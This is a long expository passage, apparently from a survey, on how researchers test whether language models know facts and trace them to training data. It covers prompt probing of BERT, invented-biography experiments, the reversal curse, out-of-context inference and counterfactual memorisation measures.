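Cao and colleagues then also hid the subject, leaving prompts like "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers correlated strongly (above 0.6) with the distribution when the subject was included. They call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt sets the likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

That criticism is slightly overstated if it is applied to every answer. On WIKI-UNI, the most common answer covers under 2% of a relation's questions, so BERT could not have scored 16.5% without using the subject in some way. Part of the drop may also come from facts BERT had not learned, because WIKI-UNI has more rare answers, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT did better when the object appeared often in its training text. But the criticism does apply to many of the gains from prompt searches.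 On LAMA's questions about where people had worked, the prompt "used to work in" scored 11.0%, while "was born in" scored 40.3%. The second prompt is about birthplace rather than workplace, but it makes BERT more likely to predict the cities that are common answers.

### Prompts that score on an untrained network

As a control on their own method, Zhong and colleagues tuned OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT-base with random parameters, which had never trained on any text and so could not know any facts. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the answers right, compared with 50.8% on the normal BERT-base. Those correct answers could only have come from the facts used for tuning. These did not include the test facts, but they did show, for instance, that 60% of the people in the native-language data speak French. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, perhaps because its search is harder there. On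 the normal BERT, however, AutoPrompt had found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One was the gibberish prompt about employers, which usually produced "IBM".

Readable prompts can have the same flaw. When asked what position a person held, BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time with LAMA's wording, "has the position of", and 50.9% of the time with LPAQA's, "has the position of a". Only 27.3% of the people were bishops.

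Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts to see how much of each method's gain came from such patterns. They called a fact easy if a simple statistical classifier or a partly or wholly randomised BERT could predict it after training on the tuning facts alone.

| Facts | LAMA's original prompts | LPAQA, best single prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
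| Hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's 11-point lead over the handwritten prompts shrinks to 2.4 points on the hard facts. OptiPrompt still leads by almost nine points, so it probably brings out facts that the handwritten prompts miss. But scores from tuned prompts are no longer a lower bound on what BERT knows, because some of the right answers did not depend on BERT's training.

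### Whether the controls test provenance

The controls make it less likely that a model guessed the answer and more likely that it trained on the fact, but they do not identify a text that caused the answer. The name filter, for instance, deletes any fact a model could have guessed, so it does not distinguish the guessing model from the redundant-page model, although only the latter trained on Pescarolo's page.

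The random network comes closest to a test of provenance, because it was not trained on any text. The gap between 19.9% and 50.8% must come from pretraining. But BERT also learned from pretraining which names are common in which countries. The guessing model would also beat the random network, since a network with random parameters would not associate Gennaro with Naples.

These tests also can't fully explain why one prompt beats another. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, gives two possible reasons. The better prompt may resemble the text the model trained on, which helps the model retrieve what it learned, or it may fit the pattern of answers in the test, which only improves the guess. The survey recommends taking the pretraining corpus into account, and Zhong and colleagues similarly suggest tracing answers to individual training examples. *Measuring Causal Effects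 of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) moved in this direction by linking answers causally to statistical properties of the training data. Such links are evidence that the training data influenced an answer, but not that any document in the data entails it.

### Wording effects in newer models

Newer models can answer full questions, so few tests still need a blank and a single-token answer, but the models' answers still vary with the wording. Besides the results for GPT-4.1 described earlier, Faghih and colleagues found that some models switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of benchmark questions when the wording changed. Models did better when they paraphrased the question for themselves, much as combining prompts had helped BERT. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so its results may overstate the problem in the strongest current models.

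*Hallucination-R1* suggests that a model that answers the original question correctly but an equivalent one wrongly may still possess the fact. But the original wording may have favoured the right answer, as some prompts did with BERT.

Models' answers also change across paraphrases on multiple-choice tests, which measure recognition. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models chose at least two different options across paraphrases for 15% to 30% of questions. Some models were much more consistent but often had low accuracy, like the program that always gives the most common answer.

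The wording of the options also matters. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and accuracy fell by about 12% to 13% in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The effects were smaller but still visible in frontier models. Recognizing an answer is also not always easier than recalling it. Without worked examples in the prompt, the paper's models failed some multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in open-ended form.

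If training on a text made a model's answers more consistent across paraphrases, consistency could be indirect evidence that the model had trained on that text. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested this with questions about cause and effect, some based on sentences from the models' training data and some on newer sentences. The models were no more consistent on the sentences they had trained on. However, a benefit from training would have been hard to detect, because for most models the correlations between answers to different wordings were below 0.2 on both sets. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose correlations exceeded 0.7.

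## Invented biographies, where the source of every fact is known

When a model correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned the answer from a biography, or it may have trained on the same question the tester is asking. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that filtering such questions out of internet text would not show which happened, because similar questions could remain in other words, in French or in broken English, so they used biographies of invented people instead.

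If researchers make up the facts and write all the training text themselves, they know every document that states each fact. When a model trained on those documents can't answer a question it understands, either it didn't store the fact or it can't retrieve it. Researchers can also choose each person's name and birthplace independently at random. Someone named Gennaro would then be no more likely to be born in Naples than anyone else, and a model that guessed birthplaces from names would do no better than chance.

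Invented facts also let researchers test whether a model's answers track the truth in Nozick's sense. Because researchers assign the birthplaces at random, a model can be right about thousands of people only if its answers depend on what the text said. For the same reasons, researchers use invented facts to check methods that trace answers to training documents, and to test whether a model has forgotten something, as with the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark.

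### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100,000 invented people a unique full name and a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is where the employer has its headquarters. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing the sentence for each attribute from about 50 templates. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

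The main experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on everyone's biographies.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same questions about the other half, and count only exact answers.

The fine-tuning teaches the model how to answer such questions. When tested, the model has trained on the test people's biographies but never on a question about them.

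With one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. The birth date always came straight after the name, and the model got 33% of birth dates right but did poorly on the other attributes. A model more than five times larger also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies while keeping the model and the training settings the same.

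| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the test people |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five reworded versions, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five reworded versions, sentences in random orders | 96.6% |

The rewritten biographies contain no new facts. Every answer in the test follows from each of the five sets, so the weakest version of the provenance criterion gives the same result for all five. But accuracy ranges from 4.4% to 96.6% across the sets.

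The failures were not due to a lack of storage capacity. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. The attributes of an invented person can combine in about 10¹⁴ ways, so recording one person's combination takes about 47 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10¹⁴). The smaller model has 1,240 parameters per person, which at that rate can store about 2,500 bits.

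### Reciting a biography without answering questions about it

The model trained on single biographies had memorised them. Given the text up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. It could continue Anya's biography with the right employer but still fail when asked where she worked. It behaved like the cued model, which produces Pescarolo's birthplace only after the opening sentences of his page.

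To find out how the model had stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. They applied a probe just before each attribute in a biography to see how early it could identify the employer, the university and so on. They left the model unchanged except for a small adjustment to its input layer.

For the single biographies, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to 100%. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the model had learned something more like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta" than a link between Anya and her employer, which doesn't help when a question gives only her name. For the reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe identified all six attributes with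 nearly 100% accuracy before any of them had appeared in the text, when the model had little information except the name.

In another test, the model received only a person's name. Across all versions of the biographies, a probe's accuracy at reading the person's attributes closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy at answering questions. Shuffling probably helps because it makes other cues, such as the birth date, unreliable. If the employer sometimes comes first, the name is the only cue the model can always use to predict it.

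A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, since this model could recite it. The match between probes and answers also does not prove that storing a fact with the name makes it retrievable, though the match is hard to explain otherwise. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) supports part of the account for a much simpler network. It proves that fine-tuning can make facts retrievable without revisiting each one, as long as it covers enough of the ways the pretraining text expressed them. Retrieval also improves when pretraining includes more versions of each fact.

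What a model learns from a biography can depend on the rest of its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

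The celebrity biographies influence the model's answers to questions about the original people. They seem to do this by changing how the model stores answers that it gets from other documents. The biographies do not entail any of these answers. They also do not supply them, whereas the pages about other Gennaros gave the guessing model its "Naples".

### Facts that a model can state in only one direction

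A model that answers well under many wordings may still fail when a question reverses the order in which the model learned the fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in one group of facts and after it in another. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

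| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. This rules out a learned link that was merely too weak to produce the answer. Adding other facts to the training set in both orders, as examples of the pattern, did not help. GPT-4 could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure comes from how models learn from training text.

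Both questions are about the same fact, and its source is certain. Whether the model knows the fact under the retrieval criterion depends on whether a reverse question counts as a rewording. It should count only if the original fact answers it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names is not always a valid reversal. "Mary is Tom's mother" does not imply that Tom is Mary's mother, but that Tom is Mary's child.

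Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on, and its developers may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training had the same gap. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the gap persists even after trillions of training tokens because many facts are rare. Calderon and colleagues report that recent frontier models still do worse on reverse questions, except when they can choose from a list of options.

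*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the reversal curse mathematically in a simplified model. Training in one direction changes one block of parameters, but answering in the other direction depends on a different block, which stays at zero. The right answer to the reverse question therefore scores exactly the same as the wrong ones, much as Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

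Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two versions of this method on invented celebrities. BERT answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 45.0%. Ordinary next-token training still gave scores close to zero. But accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, so the models apparently had to practise producing that name.

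Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for the two directions of each fact and found no sign of a shared representation. The two directions seemed to be stored separately, though the researchers acknowledge that their methods could have missed a more complicated link. If there is no such link, the model lacks the single mechanism that Davies required for tacit knowledge of a fact, even though it answers correctly in both directions.

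### How facts build up and fade during training

Most of Allen-Zhu and Li's results describe models that have finished training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to follow learning during training, with a measure that combines both criteria. They tested the model on people from its training data but in new sentences, so it could not pass by reciting. They also calculated how well a model could predict without having learned anything about individuals. If there are 200 equally likely birth cities, such a model can do no better than give each a probability of 1/200. A model that predicts better than this on average must have learned something about particular people.

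Learning had three phases. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. Finally, it started to learn facts about individuals. During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that let it use a person's name when predicting an attribute. When the researchers gave a new model these connections from one that had already passed the plateau, the new model skipped the plateau.

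As soon as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it began to make confident but wrong predictions about people outside that data. Fine-tuning it on new people damaged what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented this.

Their model had 44 million parameters and trained only on biographies. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used more realistic training in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (This is not the team of Chang and Rajagopal that traced facts to training passages.) They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with up to 7 billion parameters, and continued its normal pretraining while inserting 120 invented passages, including one about the fortieth government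 of Mars. In two of the conditions, the model trained on each passage ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

After each exposure, the probability of the right answer rose, then began to fall. Chang, Park and colleagues measured the share of the gain that remained. If training raises an answer's log probability from −10 to −6, and it later falls to −9, the model has kept a quarter of the gain. Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak, this share fell by about a × log(t₂/t₁), where a is a constant, so the model lost about the same share of the original gain each time the number of steps doubled. Identical repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model lost those gains faster and ended up at about the same level.

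The researchers suggest that this explains why models know so little about obscure subjects. If a fact comes up so rarely that the model loses each gain before the next exposure, the gains never add up to a correct answer, however long training lasts. The researchers extrapolated the length of this critical gap from their forgetting curves, and they expect it to vary between facts.

Forgetting also weakens the evidence from a corpus search. If a model trained on Pescarolo's page early in pretraining and later lost everything it had gained from it, the page contributes nothing to the finished model's answer. For a common fact, the answer may depend on the combined small gains from hundreds of documents, none of which was enough by itself.

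### A fact that follows from many documents

A model can also learn a fact that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities, such as its distance from Sydney. The training data included four other disguised cities, with about 5,000 examples for each of the five. Every known city in the examples was at least 2,000 kilometres from the disguised one, so the model could not simply infer the location from a nearby city.

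One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second circle normally crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which of the two is right. The researchers added random errors to the distances, so the model needed more than three examples. When they asked which city a code name stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred, giving the correct food an average probability of 57% when choosing between foods from the hidden city's country and from neighbouring countries.

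The model probably identified the cities during training rather than when it answered the question. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt for GPT-3.5, it essentially failed. They did not let the model reason in writing, so the result shows only that it could not solve the problem without doing so.

In another task, the researchers trained models on single flips of a biased coin, which came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. This task needed even more evidence, because telling these biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than the others did. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions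 of GPT-4.

Requiring a single document that entails the fact seems too strict. No such document exists for any of these models, so none of them would count as knowing its fact. But the provenance criterion requires training text about the fact, and the distance records are about where City 50337 is. Together with ordinary geography, they show that it is Paris. It makes more sense to ask whether a set of documents jointly entails the fact and whether that set caused the answer.

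The strictest test of causation has to apply to the whole set of distance records, as with the many pages that give the capital of France. If all the distance records were removed, the model would have no basis for connecting City 50337 with Paris.

Even if a set of documents can be the source of a fact, the guessing model did not know where Pescarolo was born. It combined evidence from many pages, but pages about other people called Gennaro do not show Pescarolo's birthplace, however many there are. The distance records show which city has the code, because if the code had stood for Tokyo, the distances would have been different and the model would probably have answered "Tokyo". Goldman's causal theory, which accepts well-supported inference as a source of knowledge, distinguishes the two cases in the same way.

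This line is harder to draw when a model generalises more loosely. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options later described themselves as risky. Those choices are good evidence for the description. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a finding that training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it behave more generally as if it came from the 19th century. The training text caused that behaviour, but old bird names do not entail anything about the current date.

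Treutlein and colleagues considered whether a model could work out a hazardous fact from remaining hints after a developer had deleted every document that states it. In 2024 they thought this unlikely with the models of the time, which often failed on harder tasks. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so their conclusion may not hold for today's much stronger models.

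### Whether the results carry over to real training text

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a tiny model on nothing but biographies, for 540 passes through the data. A real corpus is far more varied, and an obscure fact may appear in it only once or twice. Their clearest results could therefore depend on unusual conditions.

*FictionalQA* (2025) reports a similar result using more realistic documents about invented events. Training on plain lists of the facts improved question answering least, and training on more diverse documents improved it more, so a short, direct statement of a fact is apparently not the best way to teach it to a model.

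The link between storage and use also appears in ordinary pretrained models. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each of 70 familiar relations, such as the continent a place is in, they replaced each answer with a random animal, so that Paris became "crab" because it is in Europe. They fine-tuned the models on some places, then tested whether they would also say "crab" for others, such as Munich. The models succeeded most often on relations where a simple probe could read the original answers from their internal activity before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. How well a model could recall the original facts predicted its success less well.

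This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's view that a model can hold a fact in forms that vary in how usable they are. However, Mehri and Schütze tested whether models could build new facts on old ones, not whether they could answer questions. Their result is also a correlation, which doesn't show that the form of storage made the difference.

The benefit of paraphrases is less certain. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested it on 36 real documents (computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports) that were too new to be in OLMo 2's training data. They rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. In the experiment closest to normal pretraining, they resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and gave it multiple-choice questions. Each condition had the same amount of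 text about the documents.

| Added training text | Facts stated in the documents | Conclusions that follow from them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and new formats | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New formats only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases help mainly when the model processes few texts at each training step, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model did. With larger batches, which are normal in pretraining, the advantage shrinks or disappears. This may also explain why Chang, Park and colleagues, who used very large batches, saw little lasting benefit from paraphrases. Explaining the same material in new formats helped, and in separate tests the benefit grew with model size, from almost nothing at 1 billion parameters.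 But the gains were a few percentage points, far less than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%.

The first row shows why the source of a model's knowledge is harder to establish with real facts than with invented ones. The model answered more than a third of the questions about stated facts before it had trained on the documents, so many of its later correct answers may have come from elsewhere. The last row shows a different problem with tracing facts to their source. The best multiple-choice scores came from a model that trained only on texts another model had written from the original documents. A search of its training data for the original paper or court opinion would find nothing, although every fact it learned originated in those documents.

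## Retraining without a text to see whether it mattered

Researchers can't set the facts in real text, such as people's birthplaces, but they can control which texts a model trains on. This lets them test the strictest version of the provenance criterion by comparing models trained with and without a text. The measure based on this comparison is called counterfactual memorisation.

### Comparing models trained with and without a text

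*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defined the measure for systems that sort examples, such as photographs of animals, into categories. The score is the probability that a system labels an example correctly after training on the whole dataset, minus the probability after training on everything except that example. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.7.

Feldman wanted to explain why accurate systems memorise so much. Many kinds of example are rare, and some appear only once in a dataset. A single example doesn't show whether others of its kind will come up later, so a system has to memorise one-off examples to avoid missing the useful ones. In one calculation with a typical spread of common and rare items, about 17% of the examples appear only once, and a system that failed to fit them would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A birthplace mentioned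 on only one web page is a similar case, because the model can't infer it from the rest of the data.

Training involves random choices, so one pair of models is not enough to measure a score reliably. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that directly scoring 50,000 examples to within about 0.1 would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each model serves as a "with" model for the examples in its subset and a "without" model for the others, so the same runs produce a score for every example.

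Zhang and colleagues applied this method to language models. Their definition is:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models whose training subset contains x − average performance on x of models whose training subset does not

The averages are over random subsets and the randomness of training. Performance is the share of the text's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the tokens before them. If models trained with a page predict 70% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 40%, the page scores 0.3. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), for instance, still uses this definition.

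### Which documents score highly

Zhang and colleagues took about 2 million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of its documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

Text in unusual formats, such as an announcement entirely in capital letters (0.65), scored highest. Reports of specific events came next, such as an article about a Texas student whose school withdrew a suspension (0.28). Automatically generated articles about stock options, which differ in little more than the company and the prices, scored about 0.04.

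A low score can also mean that a text was too hard. Models did badly on some garbled and foreign-language documents even after training on them, so they scored little better than models that hadn't. A low score therefore does not show that a model could have predicted the text without training on it.

The absolute scores may not carry over to large models, which usually train on most of their data only once or a few times. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. They found that more passes increased memorisation.

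### From a document to a fact

A document's score is a poor measure of whether a model has learned any one fact in it. If Pescarolo's page has 500 tokens and his birthplace takes up two of them, learning the birthplace raises the page's score by at most 0.004.

Zhang and colleagues also define counterfactual influence, which is more useful here. It compares how the same two groups of models perform on a different text. For example, training on a news agency's report about Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on an almost identical report from another website by 0.12. Researchers could test a fact in the same way, by measuring a page's influence on the answer to an ordinary question.

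This would separate three of the models in the Pescarolo example:

- If training produces models like the fluent one, the page has a large influence on the answer "Naples".
- If it produces models like the cued one, the page itself may have a high memorisation score, but it has almost no influence on the answer to a plain question.
- If it produces models like the redundant-page one, the page has almost no influence on the answer, because models trained without it also say "Naples".

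Both measures describe a way of training rather than a particular model. Suppose half of the models trained on the page learn the birthplace, and none of the models trained without it do. The page's influence on the answer is then 0.5, but this doesn't show whether the model someone is using learned it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* and propose a method that follows one model during a single training run.

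Lesci and colleagues record how well the model predicts a batch of texts just before and some time after training on it. They then subtract the change over the same period on texts the model never trains on. If the average log probability rises by 50 on the batch and by 20 on the other texts, they attribute the remaining 30 to training on the batch. This assumes that both sets would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, they found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. But the method only gives averages for whole batches, so it can't show whether a particular page was responsible for a particular answer.

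### Facts that many documents state

A calculation shows how badly the strictest version handles well-known facts. Suppose k documents state a fact, each has a one-half chance of being included in a model's training data, and the model answers correctly whenever at least one is included.

1. Models trained with a given document always answer correctly, so their average is 1.
2. Models trained without it fail only if the other k − 1 documents are also missing, which has probability (1/2)^(k−1). Their average is 1 − (1/2)^(k−1).
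3. The difference is (1/2)^(k−1).

A document scores 1 if it is the only one that states the fact, 0.5 if two do, and about 0.002 if ten do. With ten documents, researchers who trained 200 models without a particular one would expect fewer than one model to fail.

The score also depends on how much of the data each model trains on, which the researchers choose. If each document has probability r of being included, the score is (1 − r)^(k−1).

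| Documents stating the fact | r = 25%, as in Zhang and colleagues | r = 50% | r = 70%, as in Feldman and Zhang | Removing one document from the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0 |

By this test, the facts stated in the most texts have no source. Zhang and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted a measure that would filter out general knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France" and pick out rare details. Among the news articles with near-duplicates, they found that those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). The measure is reasonable for finding texts with a unique effect on a model, but it is a poor way to decide whether the model learned a fact from its training data.

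Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested the effect of repetition in an experiment similar to this example. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions and answers. The data included 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, most of which differed from the original by one token in the answer. Each record had a 50% chance of being in each model's training data.

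| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on the model's loss on that record | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Each near-duplicate had about a third of the effect of a unique record, although the models reproduced the answers about five times as well. For five documents, the formula predicts a score one-sixteenth that of a unique document. The actual drop was smaller, probably because extra copies kept improving the models' predictions, whereas the formula assumes the first copy is enough.

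Meeus and colleagues found that the influence of the other records helps distinguish a unique record from one with near-duplicates. For a unique record, the most influential record had on average nine times as much influence as the next one, compared with only 1.3 times as much for a record with near-duplicates.

### Removing every document that states the fact

If researchers instead group all the documents that state a fact and remove them together, the group scores 1 however large it is. But random subsets then save much less training. A random half of the data leaves out all ten documents only once in 1,024 times, so even 400 models would probably not include one trained without any of them. Researchers would have to train models specially for each fact, or withhold several facts at once and hope that the documents stating them don't overlap much. Gradient-based methods, such as the one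 in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), are designed to approximate the effect of removing training examples without retraining.

Researchers also have to find every document that states the fact, including translations and paraphrases, and every set of documents that implies it only when combined. If they remove nine of ten such documents and miss the last, the retrained model still answers correctly and the removed group scores 0. They would then wrongly conclude that the answer did not come from documents about the fact.

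Removing too much text causes a different problem. A corpus with no documents implying that Paris is the capital of France would lack much of the ordinary text about both places. A model trained on it might fail to answer because it had learned too little about Paris to understand the question.

A group score also doesn't show how much each document contributed. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide credit. It averages what each document adds over every order in which the documents could arrive. In the example, only the first document to arrive makes a difference, so each of ten documents gets 0.1, and the shares always add up to 1. Feldman and Zhang describe their score as closely related to the Shapley value when each model trains on half the data, but for a fact with ten sources, their score is 0.002 and the Shapley value is 0.1.

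### Allowing for what a model could predict

*Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) argues that a measure of memorisation should account for what a model could predict without training on the text. In its thought experiment, an English speaker and a German speaker each learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker needs less memorisation to recite it because they can predict many of the words from grammar and meaning.

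They compare three measures, all based on loss. One model trains on data that includes a given text, and a comparison model trains on the same data without that text. After each pass through the data, let A be the first model's loss on the text and B the comparison model's loss on it. Let C be the lowest loss on the text that the comparison model reaches after any number of passes.

| Measure | The model has memorised the text if | Score |
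|---|---|---|
| Recollection | A is below a fixed threshold | 1 if so, otherwise 0 |
| Counterfactual | A is below B | (B − A) / B |
| Contextual | A is below C | (C − A) / C |

Suppose A is 0.5, B is 1.0, C is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.2. The recollection measure is then 0, the counterfactual measure 0.5 and the contextual measure 0.375. The contextual measure can never exceed the counterfactual measure, because C is never above B.

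Ghosh and colleagues propose a new measure called contextual memorisation. The comparison model first gets better at predicting the missing text as it learns general patterns, then gets worse as it overfits to the texts it has. They use its best result so that this decline does not count as memorisation by the model trained with the text. The correction probably matters less in ordinary pretraining, where a model makes fewer passes over its data and has less chance to overfit.

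The recollection measure is closer to the retrieval criterion, since it does not depend on where the model's ability came from. The other two measures apply the strict version of the provenance criterion to a text.

### Disagreement about which texts a model memorises first

To compare the measures, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on strings from formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules. One rule might produce the digits "3 1" 95% of the time and "1 2 3" the rest. The researchers knew how likely each string was and could be confident that the models had not learned the language in pretraining.

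One experiment followed three strings that appeared with different frequencies in the training data of Mistral-7B. The table shows the pass on which memorisation of each string began.

| Measure | Most frequent string | Middle string | Least frequent string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection (threshold 0.2) | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Counterfactual | 29 | 7 | 2 |
| Contextual | After 35 | 8 | 6 |

The recollection measure puts the most frequent string first, while the other two put it last. A model trains on a frequent string more often, so its loss on that string falls below the threshold sooner. But a frequent string also shares more of its rules with other strings, so the comparison model can predict it fairly well without training on it. The order differed slightly in another of the formal languages. A later version of the paper, retitled *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning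 in Large Language Models*, reports that the measures also differ on when memorisation begins in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

The comparison model for each string trained without any copies of it, so leftover duplicates can't explain why frequent strings scored low. Similarly, a model trained without any of the documents that state a fact might still infer the fact from the rest of the corpus. Those documents would then fail the strictest version of the criterion, as Pescarolo's page does for the redundant-page model.

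More training data also moved the measures in opposite directions. As the models became better at predicting new strings, more training strings fell below the fixed threshold, but counterfactual and contextual memorisation decreased. A developer could therefore report that a larger dataset made memorisation worse or better, depending on the measure.

### Whether researchers overestimate memorisation

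Ghosh and colleagues conclude that current estimates of memorisation are "greatly exaggerated". Their main evidence from ordinary text comes from 10,000 strings that earlier researchers had reported as memorised by Pythia-1B because it could reproduce them. Many of these strings are predictable, such as lists of consecutive dates or program variables numbered in order. Retraining Pythia without each string would be too expensive, so they tested OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different dataset. OLMo reproduced 52% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and did at least as well as Pythia on 39%.

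The examples make a good case that the recollection measure counts some text that a model could have predicted, but the percentages don't show how much. Pythia was more accurate than OLMo on the other 61% of strings, so most of the strings still count as memorised under the contextual measure, even if OLMo is a fair stand-in for a retrained Pythia.

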